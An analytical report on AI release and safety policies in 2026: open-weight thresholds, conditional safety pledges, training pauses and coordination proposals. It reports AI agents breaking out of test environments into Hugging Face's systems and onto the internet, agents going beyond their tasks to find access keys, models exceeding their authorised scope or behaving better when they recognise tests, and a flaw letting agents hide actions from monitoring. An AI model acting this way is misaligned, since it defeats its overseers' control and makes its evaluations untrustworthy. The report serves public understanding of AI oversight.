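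The boundary between L1 and L2 depends on what other developers have published. Suppose DeepSeek rated cyber skill by the ExploitBench score alone and had a new model that scored 50. If the strongest open-weight model were GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4, DeepSeek's model would be at L2 and need a red-line analysis and approval. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4, the same model would drop to L1 and need neither, though it would be just as dangerous.

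This rule has a good reason behind it, since publishing a weaker model adds little to what attackers can already download. But it also lets the least cautious publisher partly set DeepSeek's standard. The L3 boundary similarly moves as closed models improve, so a model that DeepSeek must withhold this year may need only L2 approval next year. A fixed red line should still stop a dangerous model at L2, but L1 models skip the red-line analysis.

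### Who judges, and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek judges its own compliance. It describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), and has set up an ethics committee to oversee it. 刘 reports that the committee has at least seven members, who come from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. Several of them therefore work in teams that would benefit from a release. Any model at L2 or above needs the committee's approval before publication, and the committee may invite outside experts when it sees a need.

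DeepSeek also decides which tests and reference models to use and how large a "sufficient" margin is, and it keeps the record of that margin internally. According to the policy, as quoted by Actualno, the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement in the field and on a young international debate. This is an honest description of the state of the science, but it leaves room for a committee under commercial pressure to decide that the margin is sufficient when it is not.

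The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the day after publication. 观察者网, which worked from a copy saved by users, reported the removal but gave no reason for it. The removal doesn't prove that DeepSeek has dropped the policy, but it shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary rule.

Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* noted in February 2025 that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had signed a set of AI safety commitments. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company tested its models internally for severe risks. But Transformer found no mention of such tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released that December, and warned that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or withheld the results.

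Other Chinese developers have published just as little about safety testing. Actualno reports that an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies over several years. Only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31, had published safety test results. Actualno does not explain how SemiAnalysis counted variants of one model or what it accepted as a safety test. If many of the 857 were small variants of other models, the share among powerful models could be considerably higher. The figure also excludes tests that companies ran but did not publish.

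Even if DeepSeek protected its users by testing V3.2 and finding it safe, unpublished results could not reassure its competitors or give them a reason to hold back. Transformer argued that DeepSeek's silence strengthened the case of Americans who wanted to race and cut corners on safety, since dangerous models would then exist anyway.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI

Alibaba and Tencent have both released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capability, according to Actualno. This should last longer than a trained refusal, because abliteration only removes refusals, and an attacker would have to train the missing skill back in. But defenders use much the same skills to find flaws in their own software, so these models are probably also less useful for that.

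Alibaba kept publishing open models after DeepSeek announced its conditions. TechNode reported the release of one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December. At 35 billion parameters it is small for a leading model, and DeepSeek might have published something similar under its own rules. But DeepSeek's policy doesn't bind Alibaba, which can set its own threshold.

Commey cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as an example of a release that is staged or needs a great deal of computing power, so that people can use the capability only once they have both the weights and the means to run them. This obstacle does not depend on any safety policy. It keeps the model off most home computers, but it is a weaker barrier for a criminal group that can rent servers, and weaker still for a state.

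### Who withholding delays

Commey asks whom a developer delays by withholding a model, a question that applies to all these measures. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model instead. A volunteer who maintains open-source software has fewer options, so withholding could delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

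In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publishing the weights gives everyone the capability at once, so this chance is also the share of the full gain that publication adds at time *t*. Commey sets the rate at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Casual attackers have a rate close to zero because they wouldn't go to the trouble of finding a substitute. After one year the figures are:

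| Group | Has a substitute anyway | Share of the full gain that publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Almost none | Almost 100% |

Publication can do net harm even though it helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers. Suppose that full access would let defenders prevent 100 units of harm and let sophisticated attackers cause 100. Publication then prevents 50 units and adds 39, for a net benefit of 11. If casual attackers could cause another 20 units, publication would add nearly all of that too, bringing the added harm to about 59 and turning the net benefit into a net loss of about 9. Even without casual attackers, the net benefit would disappear if sophisticated attackers could cause 130 units instead of 100.

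The result also depends on the date chosen. Every group gets the full gain on the day of publication, and the shares differ only later. Averaged over the first year, publication adds 65 per cent of the full gain for sophisticated attackers and 72 per cent for defenders. This reduces the defenders' lead from 11 points to 7, so even fewer casual attacks would cancel it out. Commey also allows for irreversible loss, which counts against publication whichever group gains most.

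The rates are illustrative, and Commey does not claim to have measured them. A fuller version of the model has 13 uncertain inputs and compares four policies: hosted access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy came out best under some assumptions, and how often it did depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model is more useful for showing what a developer would have to measure than for recommending a policy.

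The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, and Commey acknowledges that this rules out shared events. Another developer's publication is a shared event. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, sophisticated attackers, casual attackers and defenders all got it on the same day, which ended the delay even for casual attackers, who would otherwise have waited longest.

A head start can help defenders if they use it in time. Suppose selected defenders need six months on average to put their protection in place, with timing as random as the attackers' search, and the developer publishes the weights after six months. With the attackers' rate still at 0.95, Commey's formula gives a 52 per cent chance that the defenders finish before the weights are published and before attackers find their own substitute. Doubling the head start to a year raises that chance to only 64 per cent,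 because some attackers succeed in the meantime.

### The case for openness

Much of the case for openness rests on marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues, whose argument Commey builds on, hold that people should judge an open model against its substitutes. If attackers already have a substitute, withholding the model only deprives defenders of a tool. The argument is sound when the substitute is comparable, which depends on the task. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion alone.

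Open weights also let outsiders check claims about a model. When Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that a DeepSeek model had no safeguards against giving out information useful for biological weapons, researchers anywhere could download the model and test that claim. They would need the developer's permission to test a hosted model closely. However, they have no say over the release of open weights, and their findings come too late to stop it.

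Openness also limits the power of a few companies. The policy document that 观察者网 describes lists two such benefits, users' control over their own data and less dependence on a single provider. Providers can restrict access, as Anthropic did in the Mythos Preview programme by choosing which organisations could use its model. For a hospital or small country outside such a programme, an open model may be the only strong model available on terms it controls. These benefits exist even if the model also helps some attackers, and Commey counts them separately from the model's effect on security.

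### The case for restriction

The case for restriction starts from the fact that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw a published one. Suppose a release has a 95 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of causing harm of 100. Publishing at once has an expected value of 4.5, which seems worthwhile. But if a few months of testing would show which outcome to expect, and the delay reduced the benefit to 8, waiting would have an expected value of 7.6, because the developer would publish only if the tests showed that the release would be beneficial.

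This reasoning assumes that the tests can detect the danger and that no other developer publishes a comparable model during the wait. If another developer does publish one, the expected value falls back to roughly 4.5. The world is then little worse off than if the first developer had published at once, but that developer has lost customers to its rival. This is a strong argument for a common waiting period, which would prevent most of that loss.

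Safeguards on an open model offer limited help. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove them, but thinks they may deter casual ones, who gain the most from publication. The abliterated copies on Hugging Face make this less likely, because their refusals have already been removed. Defenders of these copies told Tom's Hardware that removing refusals helps security researchers understand how models behave. Flick found this plausible but not convincing. She thought the harmful uses outweighed the benefits, and that misuse becomes hard to prevent once such copies are public.

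### What is known about misuse

People have misused open models, but few cases of serious harm are publicly documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen model to generate commands on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The malware accessed Qwen through an online service run by Hugging Face. Hugging Face could cut off that access but Alibaba could not, and the attackers could have switched to a private copy of the model.

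Transformer wrote at the end of 2025 that there had been some reported cyberattacks involving DeepSeek's models but few concrete cases of serious harm, and that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from tests of what open models can do. For example, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases. These results show that misuse has become easier, but they do not measure how many criminals have taken advantage of it.

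A low count of known misuse cases is weak evidence that an open model is safe. The developer of a hosted model can search its records for abuse and report what it finds, but nobody keeps such records for private copies of an open model. Hosted models may therefore appear in more known incidents simply because their developers check for abuse. The lack of records also makes it easy to exaggerate the misuse of open models, since people can blame one for almost any attack without being able to prove it.

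### Whether the warnings serve those who give them

US developers have a commercial reason to warn about open weights. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of their calls for slower development was "very suspicious", because cheaper Chinese models were undercutting their prices. She also thinks that influential people in American AI try to make open models look worse than they are. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". According to Clubic, the Chinese government accused Anthropic of raising alarm to push Chinese companies out of the AI race.

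Loke and von Thun both accept that the companies' safety concerns are genuine. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but doesn't make it false. People who do not profit from closed models also support the companies' main points. AISI, a government body, independently concluded that a developer permanently loses control once it publishes a model's weights, and Flick, an academic, shares the worry about altered copies. Supporters of openness can have a commercial interest too. Clem Delangue's company, Hugging Face, depends on people sharing models.

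The behaviour of Chinese developers is better evidence of the danger than anything US companies say, because strict rules on open weights would hurt Chinese developers more. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 over its cyber skills, Alibaba and Tencent weakened their models, and DeepSeek wrote a policy that could lose it one of its main advantages. None of them had any reason to invent a danger that would help American competitors. DeepSeek's motives may be mixed, though. Inc. Russia points out that withholding its strongest models would make business customers depend more on DeepSeek's own paid services.

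An accurate warning can still lead to a rule that mainly protects the company giving it. Von Thun opposes closing the market to Chinese AI products and prefers rules like the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. A ban on Chinese models would help US companies whether or not those models were dangerous. Requiring every developer to pass the same independent tests before publishing weights would affect Meta as well as DeepSeek, so it would be much harder to explain as protection for American business.

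## Safety policies that loosen when rivals move ahead

DeepSeek's conditions for publishing a model become easier to meet whenever another company publishes a stronger one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, which cover training and hosted access as well as publication, also depend partly on what rivals do. Both companies reason that a careful company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer.

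### What a safety policy promises

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. A developer tests its models for that ability and must strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that has it or, at the highest levels, training that model further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations, and OpenAI must then protect it against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it can produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then stop developing the model until the company has specified adequate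 safeguards.

Anthropic (2023) built a margin for error into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It planned to test for warning signs after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If danger began at 60 units, the warning would come at 10, and a model just below 10 at one test would be tested again before it reached 40, well short of 60. If the safeguards were not ready when the warning came, Anthropic would pause training. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

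In both companies, the people who make the promise also decide whether they have kept it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and described the safeguards this required. The duty to stop development therefore ends when OpenAI decides that its own safeguards are good enough, whatever its rivals do.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

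In 2023 Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could do without other companies' language models, so that rivals' models would not lower its standard. It explained in a footnote that otherwise each company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to someone else's, causing a race to the bottom. Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

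By May 2025, a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The policy's main text still required Anthropic to pause training if its security was not ready.

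Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. Anthropic described a collective action problem: if one company paused to build safeguards while others went on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace. It separated what it expected to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second on its own. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

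Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their safety before going ahead. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

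"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July 2026, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it meant that models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had probably helped to double the pace of progress. A model could fall well short of this standard and still be very useful to an attacker. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its thresholds did not require Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview six weeks later.

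Regardless of what rivals do, Anthropic committed to maintain or improve its filters and security for models that could help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The rewrite mainly changed what it would do at higher levels of danger, especially whether it would stop. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances, and by July it had added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises did not cover. But a rival deciding whether to hold back can rely much less on these statements than on a promise to delay.

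### OpenAI's clause

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which could allow a large reduction if the rival had almost none. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

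It is unclear whether the clause will survive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to its April 2025 announcement when it rated Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and stricter evidence of good behaviour during training. The company accepted that these slow its releases. A rival that skips such work saves time and computing power, which is the situation the clause was written for.

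### What the wording decides

A conditional promise protects a careful company from being overtaken, but it also makes that company's safeguards depend on what the least careful company does. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of dropping an important safeguard in a given year. If their promises are unconditional, an average of 0.25 developers will be without the safeguard at the end of the year. If each also drops it as soon as another does, there is a 23 per cent chance that all five will be without it, and the average rises to 1.13, even though no developer has become more likely to drop it independently.

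How much this matters depends on how much the later developers add to the harm. If the first unsafe model gives every attacker all they need, the other four do no further harm, as in the calculation that assumes a rival will release anyway. But later hosted models can often add harm, because the first developer may charge too much, exclude some countries or restore its safeguards after a month, and an attacker who can't use its model can try the next developer's.

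The policies differ in when they allow a company to go ahead with weaker safeguards:

| Policy | Condition | Who judges | Limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | None stated, but the aim must be to prevent a catastrophe |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | No meaningful increase |
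| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | None, though Anthropic expects its own addition to be small |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Neither promise to delay applies | Anthropic | None, but it must explain why the benefits justify the risk |

OpenAI's limit on total risk is the strictest of the three later policies, but it works only if companies add up the risk from all their adjustments. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1 to 5 per cent, and each company that then relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. If four companies do so, the chance reaches 7 per cent, even though each might honestly conclude that its own half point is not a meaningful increase. A shared limit would catch this if someone tracked the combined increase from the day before the first company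 relaxed its safeguards.

The policies also differ in what happens when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place until OpenAI confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue when it is uncertain. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Such uncertainty will probably be normal, because developers can use their best models internally for months before release.

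Anthropic's two promises also don't cover a close race, when pressure to cut corners is greatest. If several companies are only a few months apart and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither promise requires it to delay.

Anthropic added an internal check. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is creating high risk, and proceeds partly because rivals would create that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report, instead of only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to rely on the argument quietly. But both bodies are part of Anthropic's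 governance, and neither can confirm what happens inside another company.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier begins with the belief that others will build powerful AI anyway. A company that withdrew would lose revenue, influence and the chance to study the strongest models. Amodei adds that a careful company can improve its competitors, an effect he calls a "race to the top". They can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing staff or customers. He tells new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

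He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The argument depends on which effect is larger. Suppose other developers would create a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe without Anthropic, and its example lowers that to 15. If its own models add 2 points, its presence reduces the total risk only if the faster race adds less than 3. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to estimate them in its own favour.

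Critics object that the same reasoning would justify racing. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, that Amodei had in effect affirmed his commitment to racing by saying that others would go ahead regardless. Any developer that considers itself safer than its rivals can use this argument, which, like Tan's saviour premium, grows stronger as the technology looks more dangerous. Amodei answers that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also now wants laws that slow all the leading developers, which suggests that winning is not his only aim.

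thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic's rewritten policy broke its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Anthropic would presumably reply that no company should have to make it alone. Admitting early that it expected to abandon the pledge under pressure also has some merit, because the pledge would otherwise have given rivals false assurance.

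However, Anthropic changed the policy before any rival had forced it to. In version 3.0 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went on without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". It removed the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. This gave rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, which made its forecast a little more likely to come true.

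### Which practices have spread

Some safety practices have clearly passed between companies. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced reports on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI adopted both six months later and cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel. It also drew on Meta's safety framework for its criteria on which dangers to track. These examples support Amodei's argument well because OpenAI itself acknowledged them, but a company gives up far less by adopting reports and criteria than by pausing.

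A resemblance between two developers' policies is weaker evidence on its own. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* described the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as echoing the written "constitution" Anthropic uses for Claude. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thought the contrast had if anything widened, since OpenAI still relied on rules while Anthropic emphasised character and virtue.

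The central idea also came from outside the leading developers. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had designed its policy in the spirit of a framework by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an AI testing group now called METR. Someone could therefore improve the industry's practices without building frontier models, though Anthropic's adoption probably made the idea more influential.

Companies have also dropped safety practices, often for reasons unrelated to rivals. Anthropic now runs its regular tests every six months instead of every three because the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve their methods. It gave up the fixed sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support such precise predictions. Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI for no longer requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Of Anthropic's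 changes, dropping the general promise to pause is most directly tied to competition.

Laws could keep one careless developer from lowering everyone's safety standards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This may be the most important way voluntary practices have spread, because a competitor cannot opt out of a law that covers it. But OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Those practices remain voluntary, so a rival's release could still give OpenAI a reason to relax them.

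## The pauses of 2026 and the attempts to make them common

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons, without assurance that their rivals would do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported. By the end of November both companies had proposed rules that would bind everyone.

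### What stopped and what continued

The first pause followed an attack in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. It began rolling out Astra on 3 September.

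OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time stopping RL training and the internal use of its frontier models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Shortly before, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, it had emerged that OpenAI agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted OpenAI as saying that it then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted on 1 October.

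OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared this to a carmaker withholding a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision. But carmakers also answer to regulators who can order a recall.

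Anthropic announced two measures on 30 November. The first was a delay to pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had postponed the start for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Small-scale internal research continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

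The second measure halted general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Of all these pauses, this one was aimed most directly at people who would use a model to do harm. Some headlines merged the two measures into a pause on releasing the next model, but a model that has not begun pretraining would not have been ready for customers anyway.

During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company also dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. These steps support the halt on releases, because withholding a model helps little if someone can steal its weights.

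*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay to pretraining of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The post also notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. The post still concludes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That gives this delay slightly better support than most promises of restraint, though the support comes from securities law rather than safety inspections.

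### What restraint cost

OpenAI described significant costs and delays to its frontier research, on top of the extra computing power its new monitoring uses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He and Altman later wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

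Scripps News reported that Amodei also wrote of "costly delays". If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead. In October he had estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June.

These estimates come from companies that want credit for their sacrifices, and share prices are not a good way to check them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement. But investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. The shares were volatile too, as Anthropic's valuation had reached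 $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion.

Most of the cost will appear later, if at all, because Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Starting pretraining late affects sales only when the resulting model would have reached customers.

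Rivals did not stop either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. Neon came out 12 days before Anthropic's announcement, so it was not a response to it. But all four releases came after Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI division, had expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta was less supportive from the start. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns.

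OpenAI responded to Anthropic within hours with a proposal for common limits on how capable AI systems may become. In the same statement, it complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards. A company in that position cannot tell whether its competitors are also holding back or are using its restraint to get ahead.

### Doubts inside the companies

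Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies had not held back enough. On 24 November Axios published an account based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. According to the New Voice of Ukraine's summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), staff feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. Some experts were confident that people could control even much stronger systems, while others wanted the companies to pause training new models for now.

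Part of the concern is that models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave better than they otherwise would. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had raised this problem publicly in September. The problem weakens the evidence a developer uses to decide that a pause can end, because a model that has learned to spot tests may pass them without becoming safer.

Twenty interviews cannot show how many employees share these doubts, but they do show that people with access to the same models disagree about whether the models are safe. Outsiders who see only the decision to release or resume training therefore learn little about how close the decision was.

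### From the employees' letter to embedded evaluators

The first attempt to make restraint common came from employees. By mid-August more than 1,000 people in the technology industry had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* attributed the petition to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The letter bound no company, but it showed that many people in the industry wanted a limit that would also apply to their competitors.

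Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a fuller proposal on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could spread across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought that slowing down had become more useful than it was in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI. Amodei proposed three steps:

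1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, and OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps need agreement from others. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would require government support. The obvious obstacle is antitrust law, which exists to prevent bargains like an agreement between two competitors to delay their next products, because customers would have less to choose from and both companies would face less pressure to improve. A law would avoid much of this difficulty, since each company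 would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with its rivals.

In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that companies should set standards together while legislation is under way, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Embedded evaluators would make this easier by checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They would report incidents and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. In assurance game terms, they could supply the evidence a company needs before it trusts a rival to hold back.

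METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, have shown that outsiders with access can find faults a developer has missed. On 22 October they reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

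Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that these embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei modeled the idea on banking, where regulators' staff sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf objects that banks accept these supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the AI evaluators, and argues that an evaluator who has the same skills as the developer's engineers but earns a fifth of their salary will eventually apply for a job with the developer. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's collapse.

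In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi called the commitment to give evaluators access excellent but wrote that the companies were not providing full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. That concern is understandable, especially if evaluators move between rival companies. But limiting access lets each company decide which parts of its work an evaluator may see, and a careless company could keep the worst parts out of view.

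### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

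The accord went further than the companies' separate promises by including Meta, whose chief executive had seen no need for a general slowdown. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor can only report that a signatory has broken its commitments, and the accord does not bind companies that never signed it.

### Amodei's five principles

By 30 November Amodei wanted a law. His second essay sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

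- Companies must assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before general release. They must also publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, must test models and audit the companies. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can stop its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
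- Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The agency in charge can extend this period.
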